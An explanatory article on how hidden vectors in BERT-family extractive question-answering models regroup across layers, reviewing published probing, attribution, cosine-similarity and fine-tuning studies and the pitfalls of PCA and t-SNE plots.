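# How token vectors move through the layers of a transformer question-answering model, and whether the answer's start and end become separable

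## How an extractive question-answering model marks an answer

Extractive question answering means answering a question by marking a stretch of a given passage, without composing new wording. Given a paragraph about rain and snow and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the system should mark the word "gravity". Since 2018 the usual systems have been transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of text into a list of numbers and revise that list in a series of layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network of that name, and later systems followed its approach. A list of numbers is also a point in space, and researchers have asked where the points for the answer's first and last words lie relative to the others.

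Most question answering now uses models that generate text. Encoders such as BERT, which output a vector for each token instead of generating text, are still used where a system must process a lot of text at low cost. The developer's page *LFM2.5-Encoders for Fast Long-Context Inference on CPU* (2026) recommends its encoders for high-volume work such as classification and extraction. *verbatim-rag-modern-bert-v2*, an encoder available by mid-2026, marks the spans of a passage that answer a question. Its makers want it to replace many calls to generative models in systems that retrieve documents and highlight evidence. An encoder can mark these spans by giving each token a yes-or-no label or by scoring tokens as the start or end of an answer. *The Other Transformers*, a post on the personal blog Barking Iguana, lists the start-and-end method among the tasks encoders do well.

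### The task and its scores

Much of the research uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. Version 1.1 has 87,599 questions for training, 10,570 for development and 9,533 for testing. Each question's passage is supposed to contain the answer.

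Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the annotators' answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words, regardless of their order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the true answer) and recall (the share of the true answer's words that the model included). If the true answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough", exact match is 0, precision is 1, recall is 2/4 (ignoring "the"), and F1 is about 0.67. Where annotators gave several answers, the best match counts.

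Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that if an answer always exists, a model can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. Their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, although it contains a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the paragraph also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a model could wrongly pick. Unanswerable questions make up a third of the training set and half of the development set. On both measures, a model scores 1 on these questions if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer.

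### From text to hidden vectors

We can follow one input through a model using an example from van Aken, Winter and colleagues' *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019). The question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" and the passage is about school discipline. The correct answer is the word "detention" in the first sentence. The same word appears twice more later in the passage.

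A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It puts a token called CLS (for "classification") at the front, then the question, a separator token called SEP, the passage, and another SEP. A typical SQuAD passage has about 100 tokens and a question about 15 (Stanford lecture slides, 2022), so an ordinary input has just under 120.

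Each token enters the network as a vector. In BERT, this vector is the sum of a learned vector for the vocabulary entry, another for the position in the sequence, and a third that distinguishes question from passage. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, omits the third. At this stage, the vectors for the three occurrences of "detention" differ only because of their positions.

Each layer then updates every vector, keeping its number of entries the same. The layer's design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It begins with self-attention, the only step in which information passes between tokens. Learned linear maps turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, divides each result by the square root of the number of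 entries in a key, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. BERT-base runs 12 of these computations in parallel, using queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and another linear map combines the results.

The layer adds the outcome to the vector that went in, which is the residual addition. Layer normalisation then shifts and rescales the numbers in each token's vector to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and applies a learned factor and offset to each coordinate. Next comes the feed-forward step, which treats every token separately: it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and contracts it to 768 again. A second residual addition and a second normalisation finish the layer. For a token with vector h, the whole layer is

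u = LayerNorm(h + Attention(h))

new h = LayerNorm(u + FeedForward(u))

where Attention(h) also depends on the vectors of all the other tokens. The DistilBERT code from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, follows the same order.

A layer's output for one token is that token's hidden vector. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with half as many layers as BERT, trained to imitate BERT's predictions. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT* documentation page gives its exact dimensions. The table compares these with the dimensions of the two sizes of BERT and lists each model's scores on the SQuAD 1.1 development set.

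| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | Parameters | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 66 million | 77.7 | 85.8 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 million | 80.8 | 88.5 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | 84.1 | 90.9 |

(Anyone who consults van Aken and colleagues will find 512 as the vector length of BERT-base. That is a slip; 512 is the maximum number of tokens in an input.)

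These networks learn in two stages. In pretraining, BERT learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning then trains all the layers further on a single task, here SQuAD.

An experiment by Siblini, Challal and Pasqual (2020), in *Delaying Interaction Layers in Transformer-based Encoders for Efficient Open Domain Question Answering*, shows how much the answer depends on attention between question and passage. They blocked that attention in the first k of BERT-base's 12 layers and fine-tuned the model on SQuAD 1.1. Scores stayed close to the original model's with k = 10, but exact match fell to around 13 with k = 12, when nothing in the question can affect the passage's vectors. So the last-layer vector for "detention" depends on the question as well as the passage, and a different question about the same paragraph yields different vectors for all its tokens.

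### From hidden vectors to a span

The last layer's hidden vectors, h_1 to h_n for an input of n tokens, go to the span head. This is a linear output layer, and it consists of two learned vectors, the start vector w_s and the end vector w_e, each as long as a hidden vector. Every token i gets two scores by dot product, that is, by multiplying matching numbers and adding up:

start score of token i = w_s · h_i

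end score of token i = w_e · h_i

A softmax turns the start scores into probabilities:

p_start(i) = exp(w_s · h_i) / (exp(w_s · h_1) + … + exp(w_s · h_n))

and the same formula with w_e gives p_end(i). With three tokens and start scores of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities come to about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Scores of 105, 102 and 101 would give exactly the same result, because only differences between scores matter. For that reason the constant that many implementations add to every start score, and which Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues (2020), in *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, write out in their formulas, has no effect on the probabilities.

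In BERT-base, the span head's start and end vectors hold 1,536 numbers in total, while the rest of the network holds 110 million, so the layers before the span head must do nearly all the processing that distinguishes the answer from the rest of the text.

Implementations differ in which tokens the softmax covers. Devlin and colleagues define it over the words of the paragraph. The Hugging Face code computes it over every position in the input, including the question, the special tokens and any padding added to bring short inputs to a common length. In that version, "detention" has to score higher than "punishment" in the question as well as every other token in the passage.

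Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If the true answer starts at token a and ends at token b, the loss for that example is

loss = −½ (log p_start(a) + log p_end(b))

which is near zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the right two tokens and grows without limit as either probability approaches zero. The loss depends on positions, whereas exact match and F1 compare only text. A model that marked the third "detention" in the example would get full marks from both measures and a high loss. This matters for any study of where start tokens lie, since the label singles out one occurrence of a word that may appear several times.

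The model chooses the start token i and end token j with the highest sum w_s · h_i + w_e · h_j, where i is no later than j. This pair also has the highest product of start and end probabilities. Vakulenko and colleagues add the probabilities instead. The two rules can disagree only when the top-scoring start comes after the top-scoring end; otherwise both choose those two tokens. For a one-word answer such as "detention", the start and end can be the same token.

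For unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues treat the CLS token as the answer, so both the start and end labels fall on CLS in training. At prediction time, they add CLS's scores as start and as end, and the model answers only if the best span's score exceeds this sum by more than a threshold tuned on the development set. The correct start token for half the development questions in SQuAD 2.0 is therefore CLS, a special symbol at the front of the input, so a claim about start tokens in general may partly describe CLS.

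### Edges, cuts and what "separable" can mean

The 768 numbers of a hidden vector specify a point in 768-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper. At a given layer, the hidden vectors of all the tokens in one input form that input's token cloud.

A hyperplane is a flat surface that divides a space of any dimension into two sides, as a straight line divides a sheet of paper or a flat wall divides a room. It consists of all points x for which w · x = c, where w is a fixed direction and c is a fixed number. On one side w · x is greater than c, and on the other it is less. Two groups of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the opposite side.

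The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the points were nails in a board, it would be the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The nails where the band turns are the hull's corners, or extreme points. A straight line can separate any corner nail from all the others, but it can't do this for a nail in the interior or one between corners on a straight stretch of the band.

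With these terms, the idea that the answer's start and end come to lie on a boundary splits into three questions.

Whether the answer token lies at the edge of its token cloud is a question about one input at a time. "Edge" may mean a corner of the cloud's convex hull or, more loosely, an outlying position with few neighbours. The published finding that start and end tokens lie on a boundary relies on a numerical measure of the looser kind.

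The start or end token is separable within its passage if some hyperplane has that token on one side and all other tokens of the same input on the other. The hyperplane may differ from input to input. For a single token, this is the same as being a corner of the convex hull. In BERT and its relatives, layer normalisation makes this condition very easy to meet. Before applying its learned factors and offsets, normalisation gives every vector the same length, so all the points lie on a sphere. The factors and offsets then stretch and shift the sphere into an ellipsoid, provided no factor is zero. Points on an ellipsoid are all corners of their hull, just as points on a circle are. Every token whose vector differs from the others' is therefore separable within its passage after every layer, with or without fine-tuning, and this is as true of "the" as of "detention". An answer token can still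 differ from other tokens in the width of the gap between it and the rest, or in the direction of that gap.

Start tokens are separable across passages if one hyperplane, with w and c fixed, separates them from the other tokens in all inputs, including inputs that weren't used to find it. Start tokens could be separable within every passage but lie in such different places that no single hyperplane works for all passages. Separability across passages would mean that start tokens share a region of the space whatever the passage is about, which is a much stronger property than separability within each one. The span head is an intermediate case because it uses one direction w_s for all passages, but its softmax compares only tokens from the same input.

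## How token vectors regroup from layer to layer

BERT-base has twelve layers, and each produces a vector for every token in the question and passage. In 2019, van Aken and colleagues plotted these vectors and saw the tokens regroup in a regular order, with the answer tokens separate from the others by the final layer. Research from 2020 measured how strongly the answer depends on each passage word at each layer, and how similar the answer tokens' vectors are. The results support parts of the 2019 account and conflict with others. Both the plots and the later measurements have known distortions.

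### Four phases in BERT's token clouds

Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 and on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks with a vocabulary of about 230 words. They fine-tuned BERT-large on HotpotQA, whose 112,000 questions require facts from several places in a text. BERT-base scored 87.9 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI. On HotpotQA, BERT-large scored 56.8 when the input included distracting sentences and 80.4 when it contained only the relevant ones.

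For a random selection of right and wrong answers, they collected the hidden vectors after every layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the vectors from 768 dimensions to two. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. They plotted each token by its coordinates along these two directions. They also tried two other methods but kept PCA because it showed the most distinct clusters, a criterion that favours finding clusters.

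As a check, the researchers ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups so that each point belongs to the group whose average is nearest, and the groups matched those in the pictures. However, they set k to the number of clusters they had already seen in the pictures, and k-means returns k groups even when no gaps separate the points. The match is evidence that tokens close together in the pictures were also close in the full space, but it is of little use for judging how far apart the groups were.

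In the second layer of the "detention" example, the token vectors for school-related words form one cluster and those for country-related words form another. The early layers thus resemble older methods such as Word2Vec, which gave each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence.

In the middle layers, token vectors group more by the words' relations within the passage than by topic. One cluster now contains "detention", "schools" and the names of countries where schools use detention, words from different topics that only the passage connects.

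In later layers, the question tokens move into the same area as those of the passage's first sentence, which contains the answer. Van Aken and colleagues call such a sentence a supporting fact. In the last layer, most of these clusters dissolve. The token "detention" is separate from the other tokens, which form one or more uniform clusters. For some inputs, other candidate answers are also separate.

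The same order appears for a bAbI question, "What is Emily afraid of?". In the passage, Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of cats, and there are other facts about sheep and mice. The vectors for "Emily" and "wolf" come together in a middle layer. The question's vectors then join those of the sentence about wolves and cats, and the vector for "cats" ends up alone. The phases overlap, and in some inputs the question joined the supporting sentence in lower layers than usual.

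Since pictures of single inputs can't show how general this order is, the researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict some property from the frozen hidden vectors of one layer. There were five tasks:

- naming the category of an entity, such as a person or a place
- deciding whether two mentions refer to the same entity
- naming the relation between two entities
- naming the type of a question
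- deciding whether a sentence is a supporting fact for a question

Probes could identify entity categories in earlier layers than the other properties. Scores for shared reference and relations peaked later, and the supporting-fact probe did best in the higher layers of the SQuAD and bAbI models. On HotpotQA, that probe predicted only the more common class throughout the first five layers and was not accurate in any layer, which fits the model's weak results on the task.

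This order broadly matches the first three phases. But the probes had two layers, so they could use patterns that no single hyperplane captures, and none of the five tasks involved finding where the answer starts or ends. For the final phase, van Aken and colleagues cite falling scores on the general language tasks in the last layers, especially in the HotpotQA model. A loss of other information doesn't show that the answer token has moved away from its neighbours, and the only 2019 evidence that it does is the pictures.

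### Wrong answers, sentence order and GPT-2

The plots of wrong answers showed two patterns. In the first, all the usual phases occurred, but around the wrong sentence. For example, the model wrongly selected "lectures" for one SQuAD question. The question's tokens had clustered with a sentence containing that word, while the true supporting sentence never stood out. In the second, the model had little confidence in any answer, and either most tokens stayed in a single cloud at every layer or the topical clusters of the early layers persisted to the end.

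The same group built a web tool that draws such pictures for any question and passage. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, describe the same signs of failure and suggest using them to predict a model's certainty from its early layers. Neither paper counts how often a blurred picture goes with a wrong answer, so they give no error rate for this proposal.

A token that lies far from the others at right angles to the start vector w_s gains no start score from that distance, so their claim that the model chooses the answer tokens "furthest" from the rest doesn't describe how the span head works. The pictures also can't reveal a direction that start tokens share across passages, because the tool fits PCA separately for every input and layer, and the axes of one picture have no fixed relation to those of the next.

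In one SQuAD picture from around the middle of the network, tokens cluster by sentence. Van Aken and colleagues attribute this to the position vectors, which BERT adds only once, before the first layer. It is reasonable to guess that their effect lasts that long, but the tokens of a sentence also share a subject and exchange information through attention. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in every layer of BERT, words from the same sentence have more similar vectors on average than words picked at random from different contexts. Clustering by sentence could therefore come from shared context, position or both.

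GPT-2, a transformer that generates text from left to right, gave a different result. In nearly every layer of the small version, which scored 74.9 on SQuAD and 99.9 on bAbI, PCA separated the first token of the input from all the others, whatever that token was. The researchers therefore left the first token out of their plots.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every trained transformer examined so far has a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. They occur at a single token position and hardly change from input to input. A token's vector can therefore lie extremely far from the other token vectors for reasons unrelated to the question.

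With the first token removed, GPT-2's last layer separated the question about Emily and the supporting sentence from most of the passage. It also separated an irrelevant sentence about sheep being afraid of wolves. The answer, "cats", stayed with the rest of its sentence. Van Aken and colleagues take this as a sign that their analysis extends beyond BERT. But the answer token is closer to a counterexample, because it wasn't separated from its sentence even though this model got almost every bAbI question right.

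The type of output layer may explain the difference. The researchers trained some bAbI models with a span head and others with an output layer that classifies the whole input. They don't specify which one the GPT-2 picture comes from. With the classifier, training doesn't require the answer's token to differ from its neighbours.

### Which passage words the answer depends on

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, asked how much each passage word matters to the answer at each layer. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD (F1 88.7) and on DuoRC (F1 54.8), which has longer passages, averaging 500 words.

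Their method, integrated gradients, treats the vectors entering a layer as the input and everything from that layer upwards as one function f, whose output is the probability of the predicted answer. It scales all the vectors up from zero to their actual values in 50 steps. At each step it computes the gradient of f, which is the rate at which f changes when each number in a vector changes slightly. For passage word i with vector x_i,

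IG(i) = x_i × (average over the 50 steps of the gradient of f with respect to x_i)

where × multiplies matching numbers. The length of this vector, divided by the sum of the lengths for all passage words, is the word's share of importance at that layer.

On SQuAD, the share of each layer's five most important words that also occurred in the question fell from 22.9% in the first layer to 12.0% in the last, while the share inside the answer rose from 27.0% to 34.6%. On DuoRC, the question share fell from 17.9% to 6.0% and the answer share rose from 35.1% to 44.4%. The share within five positions of the answer rose from 9.5% to 13.7% on SQuAD, but varied between 16% and 34% on DuoRC without a steady trend.

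For the question "Why was Polonia relegated from the country's top flight in 2013?", the first three layers gave weight to "Polonia", "relegated", "because" and words from the answer, "disastrous financial situation". Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the question and passage interact in the first layers and that later layers strengthen the answer. Van Aken and colleagues, however, found that the question's tokens grouped with those of the supporting sentence only in about the third quarter of the network.

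The two findings are compatible because a vector's position doesn't determine its influence on the output. In the "detention" example, the passage word "punishments" might matter a lot at the first layer because attention in a later layer will match it with "punishment" in the question. Its first-layer vector can still lie among the other school words. Integrated gradients would then give the word a high score in the first layer, but PCA would show it grouped with the question's words only much later.

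In the SQuAD figures, words from the answer already have the largest share in the first layer, when the model has barely begun to compare the passage with the question. That share must reflect what later layers will do with those words.

The evidence for early interaction is also indirect. Ramnath and colleagues counted passage words that also appear in the question, but such a word can be important at a layer even if the question and passage exchange no information there. The blocking experiment by Siblini and colleagues shows that BERT can learn to work without early interaction, but not whether an ordinary BERT uses it. Scaling vectors up from zero is also a problem because layer normalisation keeps real hidden vectors near a common length, so most of the 50 steps use vectors that the network never produces.

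Questions that ask for a number gave the most surprising result. In one passage, a team finished with a 12-4 record and has made eight Super Bowl appearances, and the question asks for the number of appearances. Plots of the layers show that "eight" had moved away from most of the passage by the tenth layer but stayed close to "four" in all twelve, even though the model answered correctly.

Importance changed in the same way. Across 799 such questions in SQuAD, numbers rose from 5.6% of the most important words in the first layer to 15.5% in the last, yet the model's exact match score on these questions was 87.35%.

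A difference between two vectors that looks small in a plot of the whole cloud can still decide which token the span head picks as the start. For "eight" to be 100 times as probable as "four" as the start, its score needs to be only 4.6 higher. Suppose every coordinate of w_s has size 0.05 and the two hidden vectors differ by 0.12 in each coordinate, always in the direction that favours "eight". The score difference is then 768 × 0.05 × 0.12, or about 4.6. The vectors are only 3.3 apart, whereas normalisation gives each one a length of about 28 before the learned factors apply.

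### What two-dimensional pictures hide and invent

A PCA projection can bring points closer together but can't push them further apart. If "detention" stands apart in a PCA picture, the gap is at least as large in the full space. But an answer token that appears among the other tokens may still be separated from them along one of the 766 directions that the picture leaves out.

PCA is especially likely to miss a single token. Suppose an input has 120 tokens, and 119 of them have the same coordinate along some direction while the answer token differs by a distance d. The variance along that direction is about d²/120, so d has to be about 11 to match the variance of a direction in which all the tokens spread out with a standard deviation of 1. An answer token therefore gets its own axis only if it is very far from the other tokens, though it may also show up if it moves along a direction in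 which the whole cloud already spreads.

In some newer models, a plot of the token vectors would mostly show a few huge coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. In the middle layers of models with such values there, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B, where the largest values are only 30 to 40, it takes hundreds of components to reach that share.

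Ramnath and colleagues drew their pictures with t-SNE, which has more serious problems. It converts distances into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, then arranges the points on the page so that the distances there give similar probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can show perfectly separated clusters even when the separation in the data is arbitrarily weak.

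This is because adding the same constant to all the squared distances doesn't change a t-SNE plot. If two groups have distances of 1 inside each group and 3 between them, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to both squares gives distances of 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE draws the same picture.

Their result on outliers bears directly on the answer token. They measure an outlier by the widest gap that a hyperplane can leave between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of the rest of the cloud, which is the width of the separation within a passage. For large clouds, no finished t-SNE picture can show a ratio above about 3.3, however large it is in the data. In their experiments, the ratio in the pictures seldom exceeded 0.2, and t-SNE sometimes placed an outlier inside the convex hull of the other points. PCA roughly preserved the ratio.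 A t-SNE plot is therefore poor evidence of whether an answer token lies at the edge of its cloud.

A better projection wouldn't change the fact that the published phases rest on a few printed examples, although VisBERT lets readers try others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports patterns in BERT's activations that seemed consistent on one dataset but disappeared when the same model processed another. It recommends testing any such pattern on several datasets. Van Aken and colleagues did draw examples from three question-answering datasets, but they set no numerical criterion for when a phase is present.

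### How alike the answer's tokens are

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, quantified the apparent pattern in the pictures. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and, separately, on SubjQA, a dataset of opinion questions about customer reviews from six domains, including books, restaurants and electronics. In their own pictures, the answer's tokens lay close together when the model answered correctly and were mixed with the rest of the passage when it didn't.

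Their measure is based on cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v, this is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For an answer of T tokens with vectors h_1 to h_T, the mean over all pairs is

mean cosine = 2 / (T(T − 1)) × (sum of cos(h_j, h_k) over all pairs with j < k)

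Before computing the measure, the researchers applied PCA to each input's token vectors and kept enough components to retain 95% of the variance. The measure uses pairs of answer tokens, so it excludes one-token answers.

The table gives the mean cosine for correctly answered questions minus the mean cosine for wrongly answered ones, at each of DistilBERT's six layers.

| Layer | SQuAD, development | SQuAD, test | SubjQA, development | SubjQA, test |
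|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.037 | +0.031 | −0.028 | −0.034 |
| 2 | +0.040 | +0.021 | −0.036 | −0.031 |
| 3 | +0.054 | +0.028 | −0.027 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.061 | +0.023 | +0.089 | +0.109 |
| 5 | +0.151 | +0.094 | +0.115 | +0.133 |
| 6 | +0.157 | +0.095 | +0.116 | +0.129 |

In layers 5 and 6, the difference is statistically significant in all four columns. On SQuAD's test data, it is not significant in any earlier layer, while on SubjQA it changes sign between layers 3 and 4. These results are the best quantitative support for the idea that something happens to the answer's tokens late in the network, and they come from hundreds of questions rather than a few pictures.

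The distributions for right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. *Subjective Question Answering* (Muttenthaler, 2020), a master's thesis behind the paper, reports that on SubjQA the mean cosine at layer 5 exceeded 0.5 for about 64% of correctly answered questions and 29% of wrongly answered ones. A value above 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 2.2.

The measure also compares the answer's tokens only with each other, so it can be high even when they lie in the middle of the passage's cloud of vectors. It treats the start token like any other answer token, whereas the span head has to give the start token a higher start score than the token right after it. Closeness within the answer therefore doesn't establish that its start and end are separable.

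### Predicting whether an answer is right

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from these cosines whether DistilBERT's answer was correct. The basic version used the mean and standard deviation of the cosines at each layer. Two other versions also used how typical each value was of right and wrong answers in the training data. They trained the network on 700 SQuAD and 475 SubjQA examples and tested it on 843 and 1,145, respectively.

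The reported scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for the class of correct answers and the F1 for the class of wrong ones. A predictor that always picks the more common class scores zero on the other, so its macro F1 stays below 50. The heuristics in the table are the length of the predicted answer, its word overlap with the question, and the cosine between the average vectors of the answer and the question.

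| Information used | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common class | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Cosines within the answer, three versions | 49.2 to 63.6 | 58.4 to 69.4 |
| Heuristics | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Heuristics and cosines, best version | 88.4 | 76.4 |

On SQuAD, the cosines in their basic form do little better than guessing when used alone, and adding them to the heuristics gains about one point. The majority score implies that about 84% of the test answers belong to one class. Only about 135 are in the other, so a gain of one point is a few answers. Always choosing the more common class would reach 84% accuracy, compared with the paper's headline 91.37%. On SubjQA, the gain of 14.5 points is substantial.

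Muttenthaler and colleagues also list much higher scores, up to 90.5 on SubjQA, for a version they call "CDF-aware" (CDF means cumulative distribution function). This version looks up how probable an observed cosine is under the training distribution for correct answers if the test answer is correct, and under the one for wrong answers if it is wrong. Choosing the distribution therefore requires knowing whether the answer is right, which is what the network is supposed to predict. Any approximation would have to guess this label first, so the 90.5 doesn't indicate what a usable method could achieve, although the researchers present these scores as a ceiling for better approximations.

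The ordinary scores may have a milder form of the same problem. The paper and the thesis describe taking the cosines among the tokens of the true answer span. A system in use wouldn't have the true span, so it would have to compute them over its predicted span. The prediction network also needs examples labelled as right or wrong, despite the word "unsupervised" in the title.

Answer length could also explain the differences. A long answer, such as a full clause, contains nouns, articles and perhaps punctuation, whose vectors differ, while the two tokens of a short name may have very similar vectors. If the model also makes more mistakes on long answers, correct answers will have higher mean cosines even if correctness itself has no effect on the vectors. Answer length appears among the heuristics, but the layer-by-layer comparison doesn't match right and wrong answers by length. Length alone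 wouldn't obviously explain why the difference grows so much in the upper layers, unless those layers also make different kinds of words less alike.

### How a few coordinates can dominate a cosine

The cosine similarity between two vectors with 768 coordinates may depend almost entirely on one coordinate. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but it falls to 0 if the first coordinate is removed.

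Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that the hidden vectors in BERT and GPT-2 do not point in all directions equally. If they did, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. The average was well above 0 in every layer after the input, and almost 1 in GPT-2's last layer. A raw cosine therefore means little without a baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random average for the same layer.

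Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to individual coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In BERT's eleventh layer, the average cosine between random tokens was 0.51, and one coordinate contributed 88% of that. When they removed that coordinate, the cosines over the remaining 767 explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines, compared with 21% in the last layer.

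Removing one coordinate affected ordinary distance less than cosine. Without the coordinate of greatest variance, distances over the rest still explained 43% of the variation in the eleventh layer and 99% in the last. So in BERT's last layer, distances between tokens don't depend on one coordinate the way cosines do.

The model doesn't necessarily rely on these large coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine made almost no difference. In BERT's last layer, there was a smaller mismatch between the coordinates' effect on the cosine and their effect on predictions. The dominant coordinates often took special values for full stops or for the first position in the input.

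If one coordinate has an unusual value for full stops, the mean cosine within an answer will be lower when the answer contains an abbreviation or runs past the end of a sentence. Long answers are more likely to contain full stops, so this could add to the effect of length.

Of the corrections Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardising every coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) worked best. Cosines between words then agreed better with human judgements of similarity in nearly all layers, and the apparent decline of word meaning in the last layers largely disappeared. A trend in raw cosines across layers can therefore come from a change in one coordinate while the rest of the space stays much the same.

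*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews work showing that cosine similarity values can be arbitrary for some linear models. The large coordinates also vary with training, so a correction that suits one model may be unnecessary for another. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers after its developers changed the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

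Muttenthaler and colleagues' use of PCA is already part of the remedy, because PCA as usually computed subtracts the mean of the token vectors and so removes any large value that all tokens share. It doesn't equalise the coordinates' spread, so a coordinate that varies strongly between tokens can still dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel studied BERT before fine-tuning on question answering, so their percentages may not apply to a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The difference between right and wrong answers for standardised vectors would show how much of the rise in layers 5 and 6 comes from a few coordinates, but Muttenthaler and colleagues do not report it.

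## What fine-tuning changes, and in which layers

The answer tokens separated in the late layers of models that were already fine-tuned. Measuring how much of this separation comes from question-answering training requires comparing a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from. In most such comparisons, the upper layers change more than the lower ones. These comparisons are less informative about start and end tokens, because most of them pool all tokens or use tasks in which a word's label doesn't depend on a question.

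### What pretraining already supplies

One way to separate the two contributions is to train a span head on a pretrained model while keeping the model's layers fixed. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) did this in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, using small models that process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. Each input was a question and a single sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park." The table gives F1 for the smallest and largest of their four models, and the sizes shown exclude the input vectors.

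| Layers below the span head | 0.4 million parameters | 56.7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained and fixed | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 44.6 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, pretraining added 18.6 points and fine-tuning added another 21.1. So a fair amount of the information a span head needs is present before any question-answering training, at least for short sentences.

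The "fixed" rows slightly overstate the contribution of the pretrained layers, since the researchers still trained the vectors that enter the first layer because the separator token had never served as a separator in pretraining. In a stricter version, they trained only the separator's vector and the span head, and the contribution of the pretrained layers was statistically significant only in the two largest models. These models are also much smaller than BERT and process each token using only the text up to that point, so the split between pretraining and fine-tuning may differ in BERT.

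### Comparing two models by their pairwise cosines

Corresponding vectors in two models are hard to compare directly. If fine-tuning rotated the whole token cloud, every vector would change while the arrangement of the tokens stayed the same. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing arrangements. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, applied it to BERT-base as follows:

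1. Run the same texts through the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, pick 5,000 tokens at random, and take their hidden vectors at one layer of each model.
2. Within each model, compute the cosine between every two of the 5,000 vectors. This gives two tables with about 12.5 million different pairs each.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two tables, matching pair with pair.

In symbols, if token i has vector a_i in the pretrained model and b_i in the fine-tuned one,

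similarity = correlation, over all pairs i < j, of cos(a_i, a_j) with cos(b_i, b_j)

A correlation of 1 means that the cosines before and after fine-tuning differ only by a constant shift and a positive factor. Suppose three tokens have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 afterwards. The correlation is 1, even though all three tokens have become less alike.

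The method can barely detect changes in start tokens. With about 120 tokens per input, about 42 of the 5,000 would be start tokens, and these would form 861 pairs with each other, less than 0.01% of all pairs. Even if all the start tokens moved to a single point, the changes in those pairs would not visibly affect the score. The method also uses cosines, so it has the problem of dominant coordinates. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that the method can pick up signals unrelated to the model's behaviour, and they averaged their results over three separate pretraining runs.

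### Where the SQuAD model changes

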